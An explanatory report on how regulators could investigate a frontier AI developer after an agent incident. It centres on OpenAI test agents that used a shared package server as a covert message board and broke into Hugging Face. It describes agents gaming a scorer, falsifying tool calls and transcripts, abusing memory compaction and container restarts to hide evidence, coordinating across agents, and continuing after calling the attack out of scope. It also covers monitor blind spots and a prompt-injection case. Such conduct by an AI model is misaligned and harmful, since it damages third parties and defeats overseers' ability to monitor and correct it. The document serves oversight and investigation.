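# How regulators could investigate a frontier AI developer after a safety incident

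## What happened at Hugging Face, and what an investigator has to explain

Frontier AI developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. A safety incident is an event in which an AI system causes or nearly causes serious harm, or acts outside its authorised limits. After an accident in most industries, investigators can start from wreckage, witnesses and records held by several parties, but after an AI incident the developer holds most of the evidence. This includes the record of what the system did, its instructions, the code that ran it and the model itself. A regulator has to know which of these to ask for, what each can prove, and what the developer may lawfully withhold.

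The incident with the fullest public record took place in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody at OpenAI had told them to. Two long accounts appeared on August 26. One is OpenAI's own technical report, and the other is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two staff members of METR, a non-profit that measures what AI models can do, wrote the second account with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, after six days on OpenAI's premises at OpenAI's invitation.

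### The parts of an agent system

A language model on its own takes in text and produces more text. To make an agent, a developer runs the model in a loop and gives it tools, such as a command line or a web browser, so that it can act as well as answer. The code that runs this loop is called the harness, or sometimes scaffolding. It feeds the model its prompts, runs the tool calls the model requests, manages the model's memory and ends the run. The system prompt gives the model standing instructions from the developer or operator, and comes before the particular task. The model usually writes out some reasoning, called its chain of thought, before it acts or answers.

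Training and testing also need an evaluation environment for the model to work in. It consists of machines, network rules, credentials, task files and a scoring program. A sandbox is an environment meant to isolate an agent from other systems. The scoring program, or scorer, checks whether the agent completed its task. The transcript records one run in order, including its inputs, reasoning, tool calls and results.

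OpenAI describes a training run that shows how the parts work together. The task was to publish a post on a mock social media site, and the instructions required the post's "updated" time to show a particular moment in April 2025. In a run like this, the harness passes the instructions to the model, the model outputs a request to use its browser, the harness carries out the request and returns the resulting page, and the cycle repeats. The site had no function for setting the time. The agent searched its surroundings, found that its browser ran with full administrator rights, used them to take control of the machine and changed the time directly. It then received a positive reward, which in training makes the rewarded behaviour more likely later.

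Someone who saw only the finished post would have found nothing wrong with it. An investigator can learn from the transcript how the agent produced the post, from the environment why the normal method was blocked and a forbidden one was available, and from the scorer why the forbidden method scored well.

### The incident

The agents involved had no direct access to the internet. They installed software through an Artifactory package server inside OpenAI's research network, and many of them shared one login. According to OpenAI, an agent that needed a missing file left a note on the server on May 12 asking for it. Other agents found such notes and added their own, and the server became an improvised message board. By May 26, agents had also used the server to reach the internet. An internal team saw some of this activity at about the same time.

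On June 26, agents working on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which a model must break into a piece of software through a specified flaw, gained administrator rights on the server. A monitoring tool raised an alert on June 27. Responders traced the activity to ExploitGym and linked it to the message board, but the on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. Heavy agent traffic brought the server down late on July 4. On July 5, responders found evidence of the compromise and took the server offline. OpenAI brought a rebuilt server online the next day and resumed its cyber evaluations on July 7.

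Agents were back on the internet early on July 8, and by that evening they had a new message board. On July 10 one of them found Hugging Face users' credentials exposed on the web and posted them on the board. Early on July 11 an agent got a Hugging Face production server to reveal secret credentials, and that afternoon another ran its own commands on a production server. Less than 13 hours later, the agents had administrator access across several clusters of machines. They took more credentials, some private data and four private code repositories before Hugging Face shut them out on July 13.

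METR counts roughly 1,200 agents and more than 70,000 messages and files on the message board. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another. About 700 of them joined the attack. About 95% of those ran on OpenAI's unreleased internal research model, which METR labels HPIM, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model whose cyber safeguards OpenAI had switched off for the test.

Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16. OpenAI contacted it the next day, as a customer, to find out whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. On July 19, an alert went off at OpenAI because agents were now attacking its own infrastructure. While investigating the alert on July 20, responders found evidence linking OpenAI's agents to the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI told Hugging Face the same day and the public on July 21.

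### What kind of inquiry this calls for

An incident investigation starts from an event and works backwards to its causes. An audit checks a company's practices against a standard, usually on a date fixed in advance, rather than examining a particular event. A pre-release evaluation measures what a model can do or tends to do. ExploitGym is one such evaluation, and OpenAI ran it without the usual safeguards to see the models' full ability.

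The most urgent task is to stop the damage, and that is the aim of a security response. In the first hours of July 20, OpenAI's responders shut down six computing units that agents had created, disabled 311 storage areas that had carried messages and removed 22 administrator accounts. They also wiped and reinstalled compromised machines and began to rebuild the whole cluster. These steps were sensible, but they changed the systems that a later investigator would want to examine. A security team can also close the security hole and finish its work without learning why the agents behaved as they did.

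### Four questions and their evidence

An investigator has to establish what happened, why it happened, who at the developer knew what and when, and whether it could happen again. Because the developer supplies the material for all four questions, an investigator can easily mistake an answer to one for an answer to another.

An investigator has to establish the order of events and who or what caused them, using the transcripts, the logs of the servers that the agents used, and the victim's own records. Neither company could have linked the agents' activity to the incident at Hugging Face from its own side alone. OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored with an outside service. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them and that its own inquiry had found the address of OpenAI's package server. Even with both companies cooperating,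 some details remain uncertain. For the discovery of July 10, OpenAI counts 14 working credentials and METR counts two. METR's transcripts gave no times for individual actions, so its investigators had to estimate most of the times.

A larger gap is why many of the agents stopped at once at about 01:30 UTC on July 12, in the middle of the attack. The attack's main coordinators were all gone by early that morning, a week before the alert that OpenAI says prompted its response. METR suspects that some outside process killed the runs, but does not know which. The cause may be ordinary, such as a scheduled job or a crash, but an investigator could establish it only from the logs of the system that launched and stopped the runs.

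Why the agents did this is harder to establish, and the two accounts differ. OpenAI describes the attack as a form of cheating in which agents looked for solutions to their tasks. It found that no model had ever solved 198 of the benchmark's 898 tasks, and that 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board came from this group. METR agrees that the agents began searching because some tasks were impossible, but concludes that they attacked mainly to learn how the scorer worked. To pass a task, an agent had to submit a "flag", a piece of data meant to prove a successful break-in. Within hours the agents had worked out how to compute the flags without breaking in. But in their reasoning they assumed that the scorer would read their transcripts and reject flags obtained the wrong way, so they looked for information about the scorer at Hugging Face and elsewhere. OpenAI's version of the test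 did not check how flags were obtained, so the computed flags would have passed.

An investigator can discover a mistake like that only by comparing the chain of thought with the scorer's actual code. The investigator also needs the prompts, because they told the agents that any route other than the specified flaw would fail. Even then, the agents' motives remain uncertain. METR had an AI model label the reasoning of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour. The model labelled 97 as interested in the scorer and 89 as looking for solutions or for records of other agents' attempts, so most had both labels, and METR did not have time to check the labelling closely. The motive matters because moving answer keys out of reach is a reasonable remedy for agents that look for answers, but would do much less about agents that want to know how they will be graded.

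The models' reasoning during the attack was a product of their training. OpenAI reviewed earlier training runs and found that unauthorised probing of the environment had become more frequent during one run that contributed to the internal research model. Evidence of this kind is in training records, which are separate from the attack transcripts, and METR's agreed questions did not cover it.

Agent transcripts are nearly useless for establishing who knew what and when. The relevant records are alerts, incident tickets, messages among the on-call staff, the approval to restart, and the memories of the people involved. OpenAI's chronology indicates that an internal team knew something in late May, as did the responders on June 27, the team that shut down the server on July 5, and whoever approved the restart on July 7. OpenAI also writes that the existence of the message board, and the significance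 of agents communicating, were not apparent at the time to the leaders responsible for incident response. That is consistent with the June 27 finding if nobody reported the finding to those leaders. A regulator would want the messages to establish whether anyone did, and who decided what the finding meant. OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response, and says that its review of the process continues. METR's terms excluded this subject, so the public has only OpenAI's account of it.

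An investigator who asks whether the incident could happen again has to account for changes to the system since then. OpenAI has locked away the internal research model, removed the package server from the research environment and extended its monitoring of agents' reasoning. It says the new monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. It also found that the model's tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym can fall more than a hundredfold when the model runs with the harness and system prompt of OpenAI's commercial products.

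These are claims about what would have happened, so testing them requires experiments that run the same model, or a close relative, in the old environment and the new one, with and without each safeguard. METR could not run the internal research model, and OpenAI said its own researchers could not either. The hundredfold figure is also little evidence about future research runs unless OpenAI adopts the commercial harness and prompt for them, since the incident took place in research, where both were absent. Retiring one model does not solve the problem either. On July 19, agents running on a different internal model found key material that the earlier agents had left on the package server and used it to regain administrator access.

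### A framework for causes, tried on this case

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) proposes a method for working out why an agent incident occurred and which records would show it. The method draws on "human factors" research in fields such as aviation, which treats an accident as the end of a chain of causes, and it uses three categories. System factors are lasting features of an agent that come from its design and training. Contextual factors are specific to the situation. Cognitive errors are observable failures in how the agent handled its task. This last term is meant to classify behaviour and suggest what to investigate, and does not imply a human-like mind. Much of the Hugging Face incident fits these categories easily.

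| Kind of cause | What it covers | Examples from the Hugging Face incident |
|---|---|---|
| System | Training data and feedback, learning methods, system prompt, harness | Training that rewarded agents for probing their environment |
| Contextual | Definition of the task, tools, information available | Tasks with no intended solution; a package server open to agents that should have been apart |
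| Cognitive | Observation, understanding, decision-making, execution | A false assumption about the scorer; continuing after recognising that the attack was out of scope |

Ezell and colleagues count pursuing an unintended task as a cognitive failure, along with performing the intended one poorly, so the last example is an error even though the agents carried out their attack with some skill. METR quotes one agent's reasoning: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

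To test for these causes, they ask for three kinds of information. Activity logs record, with timestamps, everything that went into and came out of the model and each part of the harness. System documentation and access covers training methods, change logs, and exact versions and settings. If an incident is severe enough, it also includes the harness code and the model itself, so that investigators can reconstruct events. Tool information covers what each tool could do, how the agent got access to it, and what state the tool was in before and after. The developer would include part of this in an initial incident report, with sensitive content removed, and give investigators the full version on request.

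One case they work through, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot known as EchoLeak, shows why the list is useful. The flaw let a malicious email make the assistant reveal confidential data. Public notices described what the flaw allowed but did not include the logs or reasoning that would show why the assistant complied. It might have failed to tell the email's commands from the user's, or it might have told them apart and obeyed the email anyway. These are different defects, and Microsoft's patch might fix only one of them.

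The framework is weakest on the Hugging Face case where agents influence one another. It analyzes a single agent, and its list of causes has no entry for messages between separate agents. The nearest entry is an information environment open to malicious inputs, which suits an outsider planting instructions in a web page, but the notes on the package server came from agents with much the same aim as the ones reading them. METR found that, of 533 agents already established on the message board before the attack, more than 90% quickly joined in. In a random sample of 30 runs, nine had received work that traced back to one coordinating agent. Some agents gave up their own chance of passing so that others could learn from the result. An agent that used a stolen credential on July 11 may have got it from another agent's search the day before, in which case its own transcript, even if complete,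 would omit that search. An investigator therefore needs every transcript that involves the shared channel, and a way to match each message to its writer and readers. METR's investigators used this matching to establish which agents had led what.

The distinction between system and context is also hard to maintain here. Ezell and colleagues acknowledge that the two can overlap, but they define system factors as those that stay the same from one use to the next. The internal research model was still in training during the weeks when the package server offered a message board and a path to the internet, and OpenAI says that agents running on this model found a new way to pass notes after the rebuild. A fault in the environment in May had probably become a learned behavior of the model by July. To trace that change, an investigator would need dated checkpoints (saved copies of the model at successive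 points in training) and a history of the environment to compare them with.

Their list has no clear place for some evidence that mattered in this case. It doesn't list the scorer separately, although a mistaken idea of the scorer drove much of what the agents did; evaluation methods appear only within the general documentation. It also omits the victim's records, because the recommendations address the companies that build and deploy agents. These gaps probably reflect the incidents known in 2025, when they were writing. Most of those involved products that people were using, whereas an agent escaping from an internal test had no user.

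For a regulator, the more serious omission is the developer's own conduct. The aviation scheme that Ezell and colleagues describe as an example sorts causes into four levels, two of which are organisational influences and unsafe supervision. Their own scheme for agents includes neither. It covers the flaw in the package server and the reward that encouraged probing, but not the advice on June 27 to let the run continue, or the decision to resume testing on July 7, two days after responders had found the server compromised.

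## Interaction logs: what they record and what they miss

A regulator that asks a developer only for its "logs" lets the developer decide what that includes. For an incident like the one at Hugging Face, the request should cover the transcripts, including chains of thought and tool calls, as well as network logs, identity logs, monitoring alerts and staff messages about the run.

### What each kind of log can prove

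A transcript is the fullest record of a single agent. Its tool calls are the best evidence of what the agent tried to do, but weaker evidence that the attempt worked. When METR built a database of messages from the transcripts, it got about 110,000, but it counted only about 70,000 messages and files on the board itself. Some of the excess was duplicates, but METR thinks more of it came from messages that agents tried and failed to post, for example because they were too long. An investigator needs the records of the system that received an action to establish that it took effect.

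Network logs record which machine contacted which address, and when. They do not depend on anything the model writes, but they often show only the first step of a longer route. OpenAI describes how the agents controlled the Hugging Face servers they had broken into. A script on each server fetched a command file from a public Hugging Face dataset every five seconds and uploaded its results there. The agents did not need to contact those servers directly, so OpenAI's own network logs would at most show traffic to a dataset. In another case, an agent got a public screenshot service to fetch data with a stolen credential, then read the data from the screenshot. Network logs would include the service's address but not the contents of the screenshot.

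Identity logs record which account logged in, what permissions it had and which credentials it created. This kind of evidence helped OpenAI's responders on July 5 find an unauthorised user account on the package server, along with plugins that could run commands. But the agents shared a login, so an investigator has to match each entry under it to a transcript to tell which agent was responsible.

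A monitoring tool produces an alert by applying a rule to other logs, and the alert establishes a date by which the developer had a signal. The June 27 alert concerned a port sweep, a systematic check of which network services will answer. The July 19 alert concerned unusual calls to the identity management system. Neither alert pointed to Hugging Face. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) lists the June alert among several warnings that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. Missing a warning is a different fault from deciding not to act on it, and an alert log does not show which occurred, so an investigator also needs the tickets, staff messages and interviews.

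### The chain of thought as evidence of intent

An agent's chain of thought is evidence of its intentions, because the model writes the text before it acts and its next output depends partly on that text. It is not proof, because the model can omit things that influenced an action or write a reason that had little to do with what it did.

METR had an AI model search samples of 10 to 30 transcripts from this incident for signs that the agents understood they were out of bounds, and found that the agents often said so in their reasoning. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." METR saw no agent conclude that attacking Hugging Face was an intended part of the task. Even the agents that wanted to falsify their transcripts showed no interest in disguising their reasoning, although a scorer with the full transcript would have seen that reasoning.

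METR is not sure why. It suggests that the agents may have learned to be unconcerned about a scorer reading their chains of thought, because OpenAI tries to avoid training on them. It also suggests that the agents may have taken the idea from the published paper on ExploitGym. If the first explanation is right, the value of this evidence depends on a training decision that a developer could change. A developer that penalised incriminating reasoning might get a model that acts the same way but leaves that reasoning out. Before giving weight to a chain of thought, a regulator should ask whether any part of the model's training rewarded or penalised what it wrote there.

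The absence of suspicious reasoning proves even less. METR searched all its transcripts for agents planning to manipulate their chains of thought to fool the scorer, and found no evidence of it. But such a search depends on the agent writing about the plan, so a model that wrote misleading reasoning without first discussing it would have left little to find.

An agent's actions can show whether it followed its own reasoning. One agent obtained a key that would have let it reboot or delete Hugging Face's servers, and reasoned that it should hold off because the ethical risks were too great. As far as METR knows, it left the servers running, but it kept investigating and using stolen credentials. Someone who read only the reasoning might have concluded that the agent had withdrawn from the attack.

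The best confirmation that an agent holds a belief comes when it acts on that belief to its own disadvantage. The agents' mistaken belief about the scorer is an example. They could already compute their flags, yet they spent days looking for ways to make a flag look legitimate, which is hard to explain unless the belief was guiding them.

The agents' reasoning is less clear about their motives. When METR's AI model had to choose one primary motive for each of the 100 agents it had labelled, it chose wanting to understand or reach the scorer for about 60%, and wanting task solutions or other agents' records for about 30%. METR thinks the two motives are often hard to separate. The transcripts are therefore good evidence that agents had recognised Hugging Face as out of scope, but weaker evidence of why they attacked it anyway. An experiment could help, such as giving the same model an accurate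 description of the scorer and seeing whether it still attacks. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wants outside experts to be able to run the models involved and analyse training data.

The public can check little of this. METR's private report to OpenAI contained more than 100 passages of raw reasoning. Citing intellectual property, OpenAI allowed 30 of them in the published version, and METR paraphrased others.

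### How the choice of transcripts shaped the findings

The July experiments launched tens of thousands of agents, so what METR could find depended on which transcripts OpenAI selected. METR began on July 29 with about 80 transcripts and about 150,000 entries from the message board. It asked for more, and OpenAI added about 200 transcripts and, late on the last day of the visit, 1.2 million board entries. METR reports that OpenAI had assembled the roughly 285 transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion. The search terms included the vulnerabilities the agents exploited, Hugging Face's web domain and internal systems, a hijacked sandbox on the cloud service Modal, and the location of the message board.

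On August 3 METR proposed a broader collection, but OpenAI preferred to continue with the existing data because it said the rest would take much longer to reconstruct. To test how complete the existing set was, METR drew 100 messages at random from the board. It found 15 that concerned the Hugging Face attack and could trace only three of those to a transcript in the set. OpenAI searched in more detail and traced six of the 15. OpenAI then drew 2,000 messages, narrowed them to about 300 that were very clearly about the attack, and traced 25% of those. With an allowance for missed matches, the set held roughly 30% of the agents' activity in the attack, even though OpenAI had searched for the intrusion.

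For the third visit, on August 15, OpenAI used a simpler search. It searched for every ExploitGym transcript from July 7 to 13 that contained the name of the board's storage location followed by "zz", the letters agents used to begin their messages. This matched 1,196 transcripts, 1,074 from the internal research model and 122 from GPT-5.6 Sol. METR reviewed about 1,300 transcripts in total, including the earlier set, which partly overlapped with this one.

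The larger set changed METR's conclusions. After the second visit, its investigators were still very unsure how sophisticated the agents' coordination had been. They had also assumed that "PHASEONE", a word that kept appearing on the board, was a stage of some project. On the third visit, they learned that it was the name of an agent that had sent about 10% of all assignments on the board while it was active. They also discovered that some agents had successfully falsified tool calls, which an earlier search for deception had missed.

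OpenAI's first search included the board's location as a term, but its results left out most of the agents that had used the board. To reconstruct a search, an investigator therefore needs the exact query, the logs it ran over and the number of matches, not just a list of keywords. By subtraction, about 100 transcripts from the first set were absent from the second search's results. The second search also returned transcripts from only two models, although the experiments used several, and METR could not rule out that others contributed a little.

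The figure of 1.2 million board entries also overstates the number of separate messages. Agents wrote their messages as folder names, which have a maximum length, so they had to split files across many entries. Of the 1,200,597 entries, 1,048,169 were pieces of 5,855 files. The figure also leaves out about 18.8 million entries in the same storage location that did not begin with "zz". METR examined these with the help of an OpenAI researcher and concluded that they did not look like intentional messages, although most seemed to come from agents cheating on cyber tasks. METR had good reason to set them aside because it was studying communication, but a regulator that wanted to know how widespread the cheating was would want to include them.

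### Gaps inside the records

The transcripts had only approximate start and end times, but an investigator needs to know which agent acted first to tell whether one copied the other. METR worked out when actions happened from moments when an agent saw the time, such as by running a date command or receiving a dated reply from a website. It estimated the times of the actions in between by spacing them evenly.

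METR tested the method by hiding about 139,000 known times one by one and estimating each from its neighbours. Half the estimates were within about 12 seconds, 90% within about a minute and 99.8% within five minutes, but the worst was off by about nine hours. Known times tend to cluster, so the test covers the easy stretches better than the hard ones. The estimates are accurate enough to show that a credential was stolen before it was used the next day, but often not to show which of two agents acted first if they were seconds apart. OpenAI said that limits on time and computing made it infeasible to reconstruct the time of every action. It did retrieve exact times for 20 actions so that METR could check the estimates, which suggests that a regulator could get exact times for a short list of decisive actions.

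Other material was missing from the transcripts altogether. The agents worked in containers (isolated software environments) that occasionally crashed and restarted. Each restart erased the recent part of an agent's transcript and returned its memory to an earlier state, but its messages stayed on the board. One agent noticed messages it had written but did not remember. METR estimates that restarts removed 3–4% of these agents' activity after they had found the board. METR first calculated 7.5%, and OpenAI redacted METR's reasons for lowering the figure. The average may understate the damage to the record, because the two largest waves of restarts came late on July 10 and early on July 11, around when agents were working out how to get into Hugging Face.

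Some transcripts also stop before the agent finished. METR could not determine how many, and the missing endings limit what it knows about the agents' final submissions to the scorer.

Agents also communicated outside the main board. They used another message board on the same server about five hours before the main one existed, hid messages in the "property" fields of stored files, and exchanged files through an outside service and Hugging Face datasets. METR came across the property fields by accident while searching for deleted messages. OpenAI estimates that the main board held at least 95% of the unauthorised communication on the package server. This is consistent with METR's understanding, though METR did not investigate the figure carefully.

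The largest gap in the records is the period before the attack. METR saw one transcript from before July 6 and no board messages from the preceding ten days, because OpenAI had switched to a fresh copy of the server. But OpenAI reports that it preserved the old server's storage when it took the server offline on July 5, so the earlier messages may still exist.

### Checking completeness with 100 messages

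METR repeated its sampling test to find out how much of the activity its final set contained. It drew 100 messages at random from those posted on the main board between July 7 and 13, excluding file fragments. An AI agent then searched every transcript for the action that had posted each message.

| Result of the search | Messages |
|---|---|
| Found the agent and the action that posted the message | 93 |
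| Found the likely agent, but its transcript ends before the message | 3 |
| Found the agent, but a container reset had erased that period | 2 |
| Found the likely agent, but not the action, for unknown reasons | 1 |
| Found the likely author of a script that posted the message, but not the moment of posting | 1 |
| Found no agent | 1 |

These rows add up to 101. METR's text lists six messages with an agent but no action, while the table lists seven. A background script produced one of the three messages that came after a transcript ended, so METR may have counted that message in two rows. Both the text and the table list one message with no known author.

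On that basis METR could identify the author of 99 messages out of 100. A sample of 100 leaves some uncertainty, which a confidence interval expresses. The lower end of a 95% interval is the true share *p* at which a result of 99 or better would have only a 2.5% chance:

*p*¹⁰⁰ + 100 × *p*⁹⁹ × (1 − *p*) = 0.025

This gives a range from about 94.6% to just under 100%. METR's claim that the agents in its dataset produced "well over 95%" of the board's activity is a fair reading of the result, but the sample does not rule out a figure slightly below 95%.

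The second measure counts only messages for which METR found the action itself. METR found it for 93 out of 100 messages, with an interval from about 86% to 97%. This is consistent with METR's estimate that it had "a bit over 90%" of the activity, although the true figure could be several points lower.

The two measures differ because a transcript in the dataset can be incomplete. Suppose an agent posted ten messages, but its transcript breaks off before the last one. All ten count as covered under the first measure, because the investigators have that agent's transcript, but only nine count under the second. The first measure indicates how likely investigators are to have a transcript for the agent responsible for an act, and the second indicates how likely that transcript is to contain the act.

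Neither figure is a share of agents, because agents that posted more often were more likely to be sampled. METR identified about 63,000 messages, so if a hundred agents that posted once each were missing, their messages would make up less than 0.2% of the total, and the test would probably not have detected the gap. The test also could not detect agents that used only other channels, because OpenAI's search and METR's sample both relied on messages on the main board that began with "zz".

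The result also depends on how thorough the search is. In the first round, OpenAI traced twice as many of the 15 messages as METR did from the same transcripts. For the final round, METR told its AI agent to try other methods whenever one failed. A regulator that repeats the test should have a person confirm a portion of the matches, since an agent told to keep looking may eventually accept a poor match.

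### Reading the transcripts

Most of the transcripts were very long, often many millions of tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). At 250 words a minute, a person needs about 50 hours to read a million tokens. Even if the 1,300 transcripts had averaged only a million tokens each, one person would have needed more than 30 years of full-time work to read them all.

METR used agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol for most of the reading. METR used about $400,000 of free credits from OpenAI, which also raised METR's processing limit from 40 million tokens a minute to 400 million. Sol's cyber safeguards interfered with the analysis until OpenAI gave the investigators access without them. For each search, Sol went through the transcripts in sections, listed the most relevant entries, explained them and rated their importance from 1 to 5. Other Sol agents read the highest-rated entries and some random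 ones, and wrote up their findings. METR ran twelve such searches over the full set of transcripts. The agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, and METR didn't have time to read and use much of the analysis from three of the searches.

The investigators found several errors. One agent left a lot of data out of an early chart, and METR did not notice for some time. Another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. The search for falsified tool calls found 96 transcripts but missed the transcript of the agent that founded the message board. The results also depended heavily on the definitions given to the model. Under a narrow definition, at least 20% of agents showed clear interest in tampering with their transcripts. Earlier, looser criteria, which also counted some other tampering with the scorer, had given about 50%. METR expects that it has missed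 other errors.

GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the incident. METR could not rule out that the model had lied or been misleading in its analysis, and worried that reading about agents working together might encourage it to do the same. METR noticed no lies, but is not confident it would have caught them.

It did find that Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to a private Hugging Face repository and had given the change a harmless-sounding description. Sol's account did not make clear that this was deceptive. When METR had a second Sol agent review the case, that agent replied that the first account might have made the behaviour sound too concerning, because the other agents on the message board had approved it. Such a bias could make the agents seem better intentioned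 than they were, which is a serious weakness in an inquiry into intent.

A regulator that has neither $400,000 of computing nor a developer willing to lift its limits can still do a good deal by starting from the harm. The victim's records and the developer's chronology identify a few decisive steps, such as the posting of Hugging Face credentials on July 10 and the first commands on a production server the following afternoon. A person can read the log passages around each step, look up who wrote the messages the agent had just read, and continue backwards from there.

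To estimate how common something was, staff need a random sample. Reading a hundred sampled passages by hand gives a percentage accurate to within about ten points, however large the full collection is. Staff can also measure an AI model's reliability by hand, provided that they check passages the model ignored as well as those it flagged. They can add passages whose content they already know and count how many the model finds.

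If a regulator uses AI to read transcripts, it should avoid the model under investigation and preferably the developer's other models too. A developer such as OpenAI might reasonably object to sending its transcripts to a competitor. Running an openly available model on the regulator's own machines would avoid that problem, though the model may be less capable.

### A specimen log request

A regulator can request a list of every run, so that it knows what proportion it has received, along with a random sample of the runs that the developer's searches did not match. This is better than demanding "all logs", which invites delay, or "relevant logs", which lets the developer choose what to hand over. If a sample of 200 unmatched runs contains nothing relevant, the share of unmatched runs that are relevant is probably below 1.5%. With 20,000 unmatched runs, the searches could still have missed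 300 relevant ones.

A request to OpenAI about the Hugging Face incident might read as follows. It concerns research runs, but a request about a public product would also need to protect users' conversations.

1. Run list. List every agent run that had access to the Artifactory package server between May 8 and July 20, 2026. For each, give the run identifier, model and checkpoint, task, start and end times in UTC, reason for ending, number of container resets, and whether you still hold a transcript.
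2. Transcripts. Supply the transcript of every listed run that read or wrote a message on any unauthorised message board, or that sent a request to Hugging Face by any route. Include the raw chain of thought and every tool call and result. Supply any surviving copy of passages that a reset removed.
3. Times. Give the exact UTC time of each action in the annexed list of decisive steps. For all other actions, give the exact time where you have it and mark estimates as estimates.
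4. Searches. Supply the exact text of each query that you ran to answer item 2, the logs it covered and the number of matches. Identify any matching run that you have left out and explain why.
5. Random sample. Supply the transcripts of 200 runs that our staff will draw from the listed runs that your searches did not match.
6. Message stores. Supply complete copies of the Artifactory storage that you preserved on July 5 and of the cache that you collected on July 20, including folder names, property fields, and creation and deletion times. Supply any files you hold that agents placed on outside services.
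7. Network and identity logs. For June 26 to July 20, supply records of outbound connections from the research environment, access to Artifactory, and the creation or renewal of credentials. For entries under the shared login, include any machine address or identifier that links the entry to a run.
8. Alerts. For the alerts of June 27, July 5 and July 19, and any other alert about agent activity on the same systems since May 8, give the rule that triggered it, the time, the people who received it, the ticket and the closing note.
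9. Staff messages. Supply messages, tickets and approvals from May 8 to July 21 that concern those alerts, the message boards or the restart of July 7. Cover the on-call responders, the staff who ran the evaluations, the internal team that saw message-board activity in May, and the leaders responsible for incident response.
10. Missing material. For each item above, state what you no longer hold, when and how you lost it, and which member of staff can explain the loss.

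## System prompts, task instructions and harness code

Logs show what an agent did. To judge that conduct, an investigator also needs the agent's instructions and the harness, which is the code that controlled what the agent could see and do. A request for "the prompt" will not produce them, because a model receives text from several sources and the harness reassembles it at every step.

### Layers of instruction

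An agent receives a system prompt, the task text, and a description of what each tool does and how to call it. Once it starts work, its tools return more text, such as web pages, files and error messages. Other agents may also send it messages.

All of this reaches the model as one long input, with markers to show where each part came from. Developers train models to give some parts more authority than others. Ezell and colleagues describe this as an "instruction hierarchy", in which a model should follow the system prompt over anything that a user or a tool supplies. Models learn this ranking in training and can fail to follow it. A web page or the description of a harmless-looking tool can contain a hidden command, and the model may obey it even though the source has no authority to give instructions. An investigator therefore has to trace each instruction that an agent followed to the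 part of the input it came from.

### The exact input at the time

A developer's published system prompt does not establish what the model received, and neither does the template from which the harness builds each input. Ezell and colleagues note that a published prompt may apply only to the developer's own app, and that a model reached through a programming interface may have no system prompt at all. Prompts also change. In May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began bringing up an alleged "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. xAI traced this to a change in the system prompt that directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. An investigator who had only the previous version of the prompt would not have seen that instruction.

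A template has gaps, which the harness fills with the task, the list of tools and the steps taken so far. In a long run the harness also has to leave things out, because a model can take in only so much text at once. A rule that the model received at its first step may be missing from its input by the thousandth. The full transcript would still contain the rule, so a reader would wrongly conclude that the agent had ignored it.

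A regulator should therefore ask for the assembled input, meaning the complete text the harness sent to the model for a particular call, along with the model version and settings. Each call may repeat much of the previous one, so asking for every input in a run of many millions of tokens would produce a lot of duplicate text. Asking for the inputs behind a short list of decisive steps makes more sense. If the developer did not store those inputs, it may be able to rebuild them from the transcript and the harness code, provided it kept the version of the code that was running at the time.

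### Inside a harness

A developer is likely to claim that its harness code is a trade secret. The settings of the affected runs are much shorter than the code, and an investigator can learn a good deal from them before asking for it.

The harness first assembles the context by joining the prompts, tool descriptions and earlier steps into one input. If it omits something, the agent acts on incomplete information. Ezell and colleagues give the example of a coding agent that fails to fix a bug because it does not see all the error messages. Investigators would find this kind of fault by checking the context-assembly code and the setting for maximum input length.

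The harness decides whether to allow each tool call the model requests, so permissions that are too broad can let the model carry out a harmful plan. Codex, OpenAI's coding product, has an "auto-review" mode in which a second model examines tool calls that need elevated permissions and blocks the risky ones or asks the user. The agents in the Hugging Face incident ran without this reviewer. OpenAI ran it on some records of the incident and found that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each. The relevant records are the permission file, which lists the tools and accounts open to the agent, and the setting that turns review on.

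Many harnesses retry failed tool calls, which can send a payment twice if the first attempt actually succeeded. A harness can also restart a crashed container, and agents in the July runs tried to trigger a restart on purpose. Some hoped it would load an easier version of the software they had to break into, and others hoped it would erase the moment when they had seen a computed flag. One agent volunteered to test a method, and METR found that its transcript ends right after the attempt. METR saw no sign that any agent succeeded. Regulators can check the retry and restart settings to see how the harness was set up to handle failures, and the log of the system that launches runs to see what happened.

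Time and token budgets determine how long an agent can keep trying other approaches. OpenAI gave its ExploitGym agents a range of budgets, some far larger than those in its products, and found that agents with more reasoning tokens were more likely to join the message board. Budgets also affected how agents treated one another. The agent that founded the main board gave its research to a newcomer that had the same task and far more budget left. The newcomer later had other agents recruit those whose budgets had almost run out to take part in experiments that risked ruining their own tasks. An investigator could measure the effect of budgets using the setting for each run, but OpenAI had METR remove the budget figures from its public report.

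The harness also manages memory. When a run outgrows the model's input limit, the harness can drop the oldest steps or replace them with a summary, which OpenAI calls compaction. If the summary omits a ban on touching other systems, the ban is gone for the rest of the run. OpenAI reports that agents also abused compaction to try to hide from the automated grader how they had obtained a flag. None of the attempts OpenAI observed changed the logs its graders and monitors read. An investigator needs each summary and the text it replaced.

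Some harnesses let an agent launch sub-agents and divide the work among them. The parent agent may not pass on every limit it received. OpenAI trains its models to delegate through an official collaboration tool, and believes this training led agents to use improvised channels, even in runs where the tool was off. Investigators can check the run settings to see whether the tool was on, and use the identifiers that link parent and child runs to trace which agent passed on which instructions.

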